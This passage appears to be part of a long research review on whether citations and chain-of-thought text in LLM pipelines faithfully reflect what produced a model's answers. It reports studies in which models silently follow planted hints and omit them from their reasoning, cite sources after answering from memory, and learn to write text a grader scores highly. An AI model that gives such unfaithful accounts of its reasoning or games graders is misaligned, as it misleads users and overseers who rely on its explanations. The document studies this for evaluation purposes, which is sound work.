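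The usual automatic check on a citation is an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues ran four of them on the six models' answers to test whether low support scores identify answers that came from memory rather than from the passages. Their measure was AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen answer from memory gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the 24 combinations of checker and model, the average was 0.53, and no result was reliably better than chance.

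The researchers explain this by post-rationalization, in which a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. This argument is sound in ordinary use. If the model remembers that Berlin is the capital and cites document 1, then document 1 does support the answer, and even a perfect checker should approve it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that whether a document supports a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote the sentence. Support therefore can't show how the model came to write it.

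But the argument doesn't explain the result of the most direct version of their experiment, in which the checker was given only the passage that Qwen2.5-7B had cited. The substitution had removed the true number from the passages, so the answers from memory contradicted their sources. None of the 35 answers from memory had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment checker scored 0.53 and on average rated the answers from memory as better supported. It evidently failed to detect wrong dates, which a better checker could do, but no improvement to the checker would help when the remembered answer and the passage agree.

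### What the model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to detect answers from memory without altering the passages and rerunning the model. Their best detector compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages in the prompt, at the point in the answer where the disputed number appears. If the model already gives 1037 a high probability without the passages, adding them changes little, and the detector treats the answer as likely to come from memory.

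The detector's AUROC averaged 0.79 across the six models. Leave-one-out scores averaged 0.61, and ContextCite, tested on one model, did no better than chance. The detector measures whether the model had the number available, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B show why that isn't the same as using it.

| Could the model give the number without the passages? | Gave the original number | Followed the altered passages | Share from memory |
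|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 29 | 191 | 13.2% |
| No | 6 | 199 | 2.9% |

Most of the answers from memory are in the top row, because a model can rarely answer from memory what it doesn't remember. But in 191 of the 220 cases where the model knew the number, it still followed the passages. Flagging every number the model knew would catch 29 of the 35 answers from memory, but would also raise 191 false alarms. Among the numbers the model knew, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65.

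Answers from memory are also fairly rare, which makes flagging harder to justify. If missing one is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging pays only when

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c).

With c = 1, flagging helps only if more than half of the flags are right, and on no model did the share exceed 45%. With c = 3, a quarter is enough, and flagging cut the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by no more than 7.4% for any other model. Someone who checks legal or medical citations might reasonably choose a high value of c, though they would still spend much of their time checking sound citations.

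### Inside one model

The model's internal computation might show whether a citation is faithful if the text can't. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They prompted the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

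Their method, activation patching, copies selected internal values from one run into the other. Let d be how strongly the model prefers starting a citation to ending the sentence. Then

score = (d after patching − d with the unrelated document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the unrelated document).

A score of 1 means that copying values from the run with the relevant document into the other run fully restores the tendency to cite, and 0 means that copying them has no effect.

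Many parts of the network contributed to the citation, and no single one controlled it. Disrupting one important part could remove over 60% of the tendency to cite, while restoring a single part typically brought back only 10% to 30%. The citation seemed to depend largely on a match between names. The word "Uganda" in the question had a different internal representation when the document also mentioned Uganda, and copying that representation alone could restore or break the citation. The model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may use a shortcut to decide whether to cite, in parallel with answering.

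A separate process for citing would explain why planted words attract citations, but the evidence for one is incomplete. The study did not trace how the model produces the answer, so it could not check whether answering and citing share components. The results of its interventions are also mixed. Strengthening the citation components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. But in a test with several documents per question, strengthening the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which is unexpected if those components only handle citations.

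The choice of documents also limits what the name-matching result can show. The unrelated documents were on entirely different topics, so checking for a shared name was enough to identify the relevant one. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test, because a model that only matches names would cite it anyway.

The study covers one fairly small model, and its detailed patching used only questions with the same sentence structure, each paired with one short document. Other evidence from inside models is mixed so far. In *FACTUM* (2026), strong activity in a model's feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with memory, helped the model cite correctly. Signs that a model used memory while citing a source therefore don't show that the citation is bad.

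### What each test can establish

| Test | What the tester changes | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | Nothing | Whether the source supports the answer | Whether the source affected the answer |
| Planted text (Wallat and colleagues, Khan and Bhuyan) | Adds the answer's words to another passage | Whether stray words can attract a citation | Where the answer came from |
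| False fact (Abbas and colleagues) | Replaces a fact in every passage | Whether the model follows the passages when they contradict its memory | Which passage it used, or what it does when they agree with its memory |
| Removal | Deletes a source | Whether the answer needed the source | Whether the source contributed to an answer the model would have given anyway |
| Activation patching (van Dort and Heuss) | Copies internal values between runs | Which parts of the model affect the citation | Whether the citation is faithful, unless somebody also traces the answer |

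None of these tests covers all of Wallat and colleagues' definition. The false-fact test comes close, but it changes all the passages at once. If the model follows the false date and cites passage 2, it may have read the date in passage 1. To check one citation, a tester could alter the fact only in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. But if other passages repeat the original fact, the model again has contradictory evidence.

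### When memory and source agree

Retrieval systems often return documents that agree with the model's memory, as in Wallat and colleagues' example of the capital of Germany. In the published version, they show "Berlin" in the model's memory both when the citation is faithful and when the model post-rationalizes, and the behavioural tests can't distinguish the two cases.

Removing document 1 doesn't show whether the model used it, because the model still answers "Berlin" from memory. Memory acts like a second copy of the evidence, as in the example of the wet wall, except that the tester can't delete it. Changing "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in the document creates a conflict with the model's memory. If the model then answers "Hamburg", it can use the document, but it may not have needed to when the document said "Berlin". If it still answers "Berlin", it may have rejected the document only because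 the claim was false.

Asking the model what it used is also unreliable. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report what their answers relied on. They gave models questions along with a suggested answer from the user, then removed the suggestion and sampled four more answers. If the model rarely gave the suggested answer without the suggestion, the suggestion had influenced it. If it gave that answer at least three times out of four, it would probably have given it anyway. The table shows how often models credited a correct suggestion that they agreed with.

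| Model | Suggestion changed the answer | Model would have given the answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 21% |
| Nine other frontier models | 13% | 5% |

GPT-5 mini's credits were almost useless for telling the two situations apart. GPT-5.5 did better but omitted half of the suggestions that had changed its answer. The other nine models rarely credited any suggestion.

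Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of such removal tests, and the models' reports became much more accurate. One test used passages that a language model had written to argue for wrong answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it had changed the answer and in 65% of the cases where it had not. After training, the first figure was 86% to 92% and the second was 21% to 38%. A perfect score would still show only that the model's reports match the results of removal tests. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a source can reinforce an answer without changing it, so a model that reports relying on nothing may still have drawn on the source.

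For a fact the model already knows, then, it is safer to report what the tests measured, for example, that the document supports the answer and that the model gives the same answer without it. We can conclude more when the model can't already know the fact, because the document is newer than its training or was never public. In the damp pipeline, no model learned in training what the moisture meter read in one particular bedroom, so if the answer quotes the reading correctly, the number almost certainly came from the report. That doesn't show that the reading affected the yes-or-no decision.

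## Reasoning text within and between stages

Free-form reasoning appears to describe how the model got from its sources to its answer, whereas a citation only identifies a source. A stage in a pipeline may write reasoning for its own use before giving its output, or it may pass the reasoning on to another stage. In the damp pipeline, the decider could write a paragraph about the house and then answer yes, or a separate model, the assessor, could write the paragraph for the decider to read.

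Many researchers rely on reasoning text as an explanation. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation, for example because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading it. Among medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

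Reasoning text explains an answer only if it influences the answer and describes the answer's other important causes, and it can do either without the other.

### Planted cues and inserted mistakes

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations leave out causes of their answers by planting a cue in the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option (A). The cue pulled many answers towards (A), but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read for cue-following answers mentioned a cue. Claude 1.0 normally judged "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" a plausible sentence about soccer. When the cue favoured "implausible", the model wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf.

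A later blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, interprets this experiment as a test of the simple chain from question to reasoning to answer, with the reasoning held roughly constant. But in the Rooney example, the reasoning changed along with the answer. The cue may have worked through the sentence about American football, and deleting that sentence might well restore the original answer. That test would show that the reasoning influenced the answer, even though the reasoning left out why the sentence was there, much like a selector that decides first and then picks matching lines. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests regenerating the reasoning from different points to find where a hint begins to shift the answer.

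*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether a model's reasoning influences its answer, by cutting the reasoning short or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning, which may be why it relied on the text so little. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning had a fair amount of influence on the answers but barely improved accuracy.

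### What reasoning models leave out

Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer, usually in a separate section. A stage that uses such a model therefore produces two texts, and the pipeline's builder may log or pass on only the shorter one, the answer.

That choice can hide what influenced an answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer, more than half of the answer texts did not acknowledge the hint, and in 11.8% of cases neither the answer text nor the working did. In an extreme case from *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its working and in none of its answers. Those figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but a later stage that received only this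 model's answers would have had no sign of the hints.

The reasoning text also often leaves out what influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 study of hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. How to interpret such figures is open to reasonable doubt. A model can choose the hinted option by guessing, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic may not have fully corrected for this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that failing to mention a hint is not the same as being unfaithful. It takes cases that a hint test classed as unfaithful, replaces the reasoning with three dots, and reclassifies the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the reasoning influenced the answer, but a landlord who wants to know why the pipeline answered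 yes still won't find the hint in the text.

Planted hints are artificial, but misleading reasoning also occurs without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The paper also describes cases where the reasoning contained nothing false but gave no basis for predicting what the model would do.

### Edits to a model's own reasoning

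Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed arguments into the working of 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 problems in seven kinds of task. The inserted text always argued for a different conclusion from the one the model had reached in a normal run. The model then continued from the insertion and answered. The researchers counted its reasoning as faithful if it met three conditions:

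1. In the normal run, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion.
2. After the insertion, they still do, and any departure from the inserted argument comes with an explanation of what was wrong with it.
3. The insertion changes the conclusion of either the model's own reasoning or its answer.

At least one condition failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures were of the second condition, usually because a model changed its conclusion without explanation. Failures in the normal run were comparatively rare, so the 49.7% isn't the share of ordinary outputs with unfaithful reasoning, just as the 57% from the planted-text test wasn't the share of unfaithful citations.

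A careful model can also fail the third condition. Suppose the damp pipeline's decider normally answers yes, and a tester inserts an argument that the stain is only coffee. If the decider writes that coffee wouldn't explain the high meter reading and answers yes again, its text explains its answer rather well. It still fails under the formula because neither its conclusion nor its answer changed.

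Scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. They averaged 24.2% for programming and 28.1% for mathematics, compared with 70.2% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that to solve a problem with one right answer, a model has to abandon wrong steps, and often does so silently, whereas a legal argument can continue from a doubtful premise. Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. This kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers in the right format, whether or not the reasoning leads to them.

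The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning that passes between stages. Han and colleagues inserted text into the model's own reasoning, which is difficult to do with closed models. When they inserted it into an ordinary conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. A decider that reads an assessor's paragraph also receives reasoning from outside, and it may rely on that paragraph more or less than on its own reasoning. Testers should therefore edit the text at the point where the pipeline delivers it to the decider.

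von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the working of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times. The models usually recovered and got the right answer, especially the larger ones, though early edits did more harm. All the problems were ones that every model had solved before.

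Recovery from an error can be fully faithful. The models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and then corrected the error openly. But von Recum and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't distinguish open corrections from silent ones. To recover, a model also needs to be able to write more text, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. A decider that receives finished reasoning and may answer only yes or no cannot show that it found a mistake.

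In one experiment, when another model paraphrased a model's reasoning, expressions of doubt disappeared and accuracy fell, even though the paraphrase was supposed to preserve the content. Adding a stage to tidy up reasoning, or passing a summary between stages, could have a similar effect.

### Splitting a question into separate calls

One way to address cues that can distort reasoning is to keep them out of the model calls that do the reasoning. Turpin's post *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting* recommends making reasoning less dependent on context for this purpose, for example by breaking problems into parts.

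Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested the idea with a model closely related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. They compared three methods:

- **Chain of thought:** one call reasons freely.
- **Subquestions in one call:** one call writes smaller questions, such as when The Shins formed, and answers each in turn.
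- **Subquestions in separate calls:** one call writes the smaller questions, and a fresh call answers each without seeing the original question. A last call receives the original question and all the smaller answers.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
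| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions, even in one call (middle column), tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake, which is evidence that the answer depended more on the text. But only separate calls protected against the user's suggestion. With one call, the suggestion reduced accuracy more than it did with ordinary chain of thought.

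The call that answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" doesn't receive the user's suggestion or the question of which band came first, so the suggestion can't affect the date unless the subquestion itself includes it. When everything happens in one call, the suggestion is in the prompt while the model writes every date.

Even with separate calls, the suggestion can affect the final answer in two ways. The call that writes the subquestions sees the suggestion and could write slanted ones. The last call sees the original question, including the suggestion, so it can ignore the answers to the subquestions, as in any open design. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed to the remaining 9.2-point loss. A tester could do so by giving the suggestion to only one of the two calls at a time.

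Another cue, making (A) the right answer to every worked example, had little effect on any of the three methods, so this test did not distinguish them. Using separate calls also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, much like the problem with the labeller that judged each line about the boiler on its own. In other cases, the answers to the subquestions supported several options, and the model chose one without explaining why. These results all come from one 2023 model, and newer ones may write better subquestions.

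### Three links in a search agent

A search agent creates its own pipeline as it runs. It writes a thought, sends a search query, receives text, and repeats these steps until it answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu et al., 2025) proposes scores for three links in this sequence and a training method, VERITAS, that rewards good scores. The table gives the results for Search-R1, one of the agents from the citation tests, on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

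| Link | What the score checks | Scored by | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought to search | The thought justifies the query | Judge model | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| Evidence to thought | The next thought reflects the retrieved text | Judge model | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Thought to answer | The last thought contains the answer | Text match | 80.8% | 77.4% |

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues also ran an entailment checker on the first and last links. The last link scored only 58.3% on Natural Questions, which they attribute to the checker working poorly on very short answers.

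The judge and the entailment checker measure logical support, and the text match measures only shared words. None of the scores measures causal influence, since nobody edited a thought or a retrieved passage to see what changed. As with citations, an agent that answers from memory can still score well on every link. One could test influence by changing a fact in the retrieved text and regenerating the next thought, then changing the last thought and regenerating only the answer.

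Low scores are more informative. A version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate on Natural Questions (48.8% against 48.0%), but its last thought contained the answer only 3.2% of the time. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. Its last thoughts can't have supplied most of its answers, so a log of them would explain very little.

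For training, Xu and colleagues used

reward = correctness + 0.05 × evidence-to-thought score + 0.02 × thought-to-answer score.

The reward left out the link from thought to search because that link's scores were already high. Rewarding only correctness and the evidence link worked best. Averaged over seven datasets, this version raised accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7% and the evidence score from 60.8% to 69.7%. The thought-to-answer score also rose, from 80.8% to 86.9%, although this version did not reward that link.

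The gain in accuracy is small but fairly stable across repeated runs. The gain in the evidence score is harder to interpret, because the small model that supplied this reward during training also graded the results. Its judgments had matched one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples before that training, but an agent can learn to write text that a particular grader scores highly. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this when they rewarded the evidence link from the start: the evidence score reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Their successful version introduced the reward gradually, after a first round of training on correctness alone.

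### Readable structure and action logs

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to divide their working into labelled sections, including a restatement of the problem, a list of facts and a plan. They report a 44.0% improvement in interpretability, measured by whether the sections appear in order, whether the main reasoning refers back to them, and whether a judge model finds the text easier to follow than ordinary reasoning. During training, a model got the full reward for cross-references if its reasoning contained the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan".

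This makes the steps easier to read, but a model could still write an excellent plan after settling on an answer.

Sun and colleagues score faithfulness separately, partly by counting how often a model mentions a hint that turned its wrong answer into a right one. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, their 8-billion-parameter model mentioned such hints 93.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a similar model without the sections. They attribute the improvement partly to the list of facts, where the model is supposed to write down everything it will use. This disclosure is useful, but a model that copied its whole prompt into the list would mention every hint, including those that had no effect on its answer.

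Agents also leave records of their actions that don't depend on their own descriptions. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" and recommend matching each stated intention with the action, the tool's output and the resulting change. If an agent writes that it will check a booking and then cancels it, the log shows the mismatch. Using a judge model to read the logs, they found that errors in keeping track of the current situation were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This shows where to look for a fault, but not that these errors caused the failures, because they did not correct the errors and rerun the agents.

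### Reasoning that helps prediction

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), Wenshuo Wang argues that reasoning text can help to predict a decision without explaining it. The paper concerns models that predict and explain people's choices. For example, a model might correctly predict that somebody will refuse a gamble, and write that the person dislikes losses. But the person could have refused out of habit, or because they only looked at the worst outcome. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. Text that improves predictions is the best of the usual evidence for the third, but a system that predicts well and then makes up a plausible reason could also produce such text.

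Wang proposes comparing the reasoning with a weaker alternative, such as reasons that another model writes after learning the choice. If those reasons are just as plausible and just as useful for prediction, then plausibility and usefulness for prediction are not evidence that the original reasoning identified the cause.

The same comparison works in a pipeline, where the decision being explained is the model's own. A paragraph that ends "so the house is probably damp" will predict the decider's answer almost perfectly, and so will a paragraph written afterwards by a model that was given the answer.

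### When the task needs the reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR argues that requiring a complete account is too strict a standard and suggests thinking of reasoning as a scratchpad. If a model can't do a task without writing things down, the text should contain useful information about how it did the task, even if it leaves other things out.

To test this, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the questions were not multiple choice, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out, such as a note in a code file that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how likely each model was to solve each clue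 without writing any reasoning.

Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the main steps of working it out. Accepting either one is a looser standard than most hint studies use. When METR required models to mention the clue, they often failed, even with complex clues. But a reader who sees a model count the letters of a Latin phrase and add 4,002 can tell where the answer came from, even if the model doesn't call it a clue.

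METR then had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. Even for clues that needed no written reasoning, it identified 99% of the runs on average.

These are strong results, but the set-up made detection easier. The runs with clues used questions the models couldn't solve, while the runs without clues used questions they sometimes could. Failed attempts followed by a sudden answer may therefore have revealed that a model had used a clue. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. It made modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning by using other prompts, but these didn't change the results.

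METR's findings fit those of Lanham and colleagues, whose model relied on its reasoning most for the algebra it couldn't do otherwise. They seem to conflict with the low *RFEval* scores for mathematics, but METR's models had no solutions of their own to fall back on. Han and colleagues inserted wrong arguments into problems that models could often solve themselves, so those models could go back to their own solutions without saying so.

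Many pipeline stages are closer to the easy case, in which the model can decide without writing anything down. For example, a decider can tell that a house is damp from a line about a wet wall. If it relied on the tenant's complaint instead, it could still write a sensible paragraph about the wall, and a detector like METR's would have no failed calculation to detect. The reasoning is likely to be more informative when a stage has to combine a dozen dates or add up a long bill.

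A builder can test whether a stage needs its reasoning text by running it on a few hundred cases with the reasoning switched off. If accuracy drops sharply, the stage needs the text, and the text probably records much of the model's work. If accuracy stays the same, the model could have reached its answers without the text. To find out whether the model used the text anyway, the builder has to edit it and see whether the answers change.

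## Whether intermediate outputs help people

An intermediate output can be useful even if it had no effect on the decision. Suppose again that the damp pipeline's log records a stain and a meter reading, but the decider relied on the tenant's complaint. An inspector who wants to know whether the house is damp can check the wall for the stain. If it is there, the answer is probably right, and it doesn't matter to the inspector that the stain didn't affect the decision. But the same log tells an engineer nothing about how to stop the pipeline from answering yes whenever a tenant complains.

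### Which uses need faithfulness

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of source a person might need. A corroborative source supports what the model wrote, and a contributive source affected it. The paper defines contribution mainly for training documents, but an appendix extends it to text in the prompt, where contribution depends on what the model would have written without that text. A removal test checks this by running the model again with the text removed.

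Some people need both corroborative and contributive sources. In one of the paper's examples, a lawyer uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs corroborative sources to check that the contract complies with local law, and these can come from a database that the model never used. The lawyer also needs contributive sources to check that the model hasn't taken clauses from another state's contracts.

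The same distinction applies to four things that a person might do with a pipeline's log.

| Use | The person's question | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a decision | Is the answer right? | Corroborating evidence, and any evidence against the answer |
| Finding the stage that failed | What should I change to prevent this error? | The outputs that contributed to the decision |
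| Contesting a decision | Should this decision stand? | Depends on the grounds |
| Predicting the system | What will it decide about a different report? | The outputs that contributed to the decision |

People need to know the real cause of a decision to predict how the pipeline will decide other cases. Someone who believes the stain decided the case will expect a "no" for an unstained house whose tenant complained, but the pipeline will answer "yes".

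Debugging also requires knowing the real cause, and usually a more complete list of causes. One good source can be enough to check an answer, but an engineer who fixes one of three causes may still get the same error. The paper recommends corroborative sources for debugging as well, because a text can influence an answer without being related to it in meaning.

It is less clear whether intermediate outputs help people contest a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways to dispute a decision that comes with selected text. A person can object that the model wrongly ignored unselected words, or argue that the selected words should have led to a different outcome. Both objections assume that the selection is faithful. But a landlord could instead ask a human official to decide again from the full report, and would then need only evidence about the house. That evidence wouldn't settle a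 complaint that the pipeline used something improper, such as the tenant's name, because the decision could be improper even if the house is damp.

Abbas and colleagues take a stricter view of checking, writing that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim but did not produce it. That seems too strong. If a model produces a date from memory and a reliable document gives the same date, the reader has more reason to believe it than if they had only the model's answer. The real danger is selective citation. If only one of five retrieved passages agrees with the model's answer and the model cites only that one, the reader will find a genuine source for a doubtful claim. Showing the reader the other four passages would help more than proving that the model used the one it cited.

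### When the answer is wrong

In principle, then, an unfaithful source can help people check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that tests this rather well, although they designed it for a different purpose. Each of the 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI that was right half the time. Theta's response could include an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither, and each participant saw all four versions, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

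The explanations and links could not have influenced Theta's answers. The researchers set each answer in advance, used ChatGPT to generate an explanation supporting it, and took the links from a separate search tool, Perplexity. The explanations and links could therefore help people only by corroborating those answers. The table shows how often people's own final answers were right.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
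|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Sources alone were associated with better accuracy in both rows, partly because the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages.

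Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people ended up with the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where they clicked and 24.2% of those where they had links but didn't click. Since people chose whether to click, some of that difference may reflect how careful they were to begin with.

The best display depends on how often the system is right. On these figures, sources alone beat sources with an explanation only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people shown both would score about 74%, while someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. The 74% is a rough estimate, because people would probably learn to trust a better system more. Still, the display that does best in a study with many wrong answers can differ from the one that works best in practice.

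People also did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. They were right 30.3% of the time in those cases, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. One self-contradictory explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because it involves different questions. Still, it is a reason to show the outputs of several stages side by side, so that readers can notice disagreements.

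Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly showed how it had reached its answers, often because it gave sources or worked step by step. So when a source is good for checking an answer, people may also rely on it for prediction or debugging, where it can mislead them.

### Retrieved text or the model's explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a setup closer to a pipeline. A search program fetched ten Wikipedia passages about a claim, and GPT-3.5 read them and wrote a verdict with a short explanation. Each of five groups of 16 people saw a different part of this output. Every person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify.

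| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An argument for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people scored 74% with GPT-3.5's explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have scored higher by accepting all of them.

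Adding the explanation to the passages didn't reliably help or harm. The groups were small, and each figure for wrong verdicts comes from only about 70 judgments. Everyone who saw the ordinary explanation also saw the verdict, while the passage group saw no verdict. Because no group saw the verdict alone, the comparison can't separate the explanation's effect on over-reliance from the effect of knowing the model's answer.

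GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the advantage of arguing both sides has reappeared. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned 25 people to each of several kinds of explanation and measured

false trust = wrong answers that people judged correct / all answers that people judged correct.

False trust was 41.9% for people who read the model's reasoning, 43.6% for those who read a summary of it, and lowest for those who read the case for and against the answer. These percentages depend on how many wrong answers the test contained, so they can be used to compare the groups but not to estimate errors in ordinary use. For the damp pipeline, a display of the case for and against would put the strongest lines for "damp" next to the strongest lines for "dry".

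### Recognising which steps mattered

Debugging and prediction both require people to tell which steps affected later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later target sentence. If the target's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

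They then gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions about these results. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target changed when the influential sentence was missing. They picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 50%. More education, more experience with AI and more time per question made no detectable difference. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the answer they agreed on was right only about 40% of the time.

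In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" affected the target sentence, but deleting the earlier sentence that restates the 60 metres, which is a natural choice, did not.

This example shows a limitation of the test as well as of the people. The problem also gives the length of each sprint, so the sentence with the 60 metres was redundant, but someone who chose it had still identified information that the model may well have used. The deletions also changed the next thing the model wrote, which its final answer doesn't always depend on. The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence from reasoning text, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts an answer depends on.

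People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9%, which is below chance, on Qwen3-32B's. Some models' texts may therefore be much easier to interpret than others'.

Longer records of what an agent did can create a similar false impression. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people compared several ways of displaying an agent's work. Six of them accepted a wrong outcome and explained that the process had seemed reasonable. Four explained their misplaced trust by saying that the agent had supplied evidence. The record sometimes helped. One participant noticed that the agent had skipped one of the criteria for its decision, and two found errors by reading a list of the assumptions it had made. The damp pipeline could similarly include a note that the labeller judged each line without seeing the others, which could prompt a reader to look for missing dates.

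### Seeing the stages and finding errors

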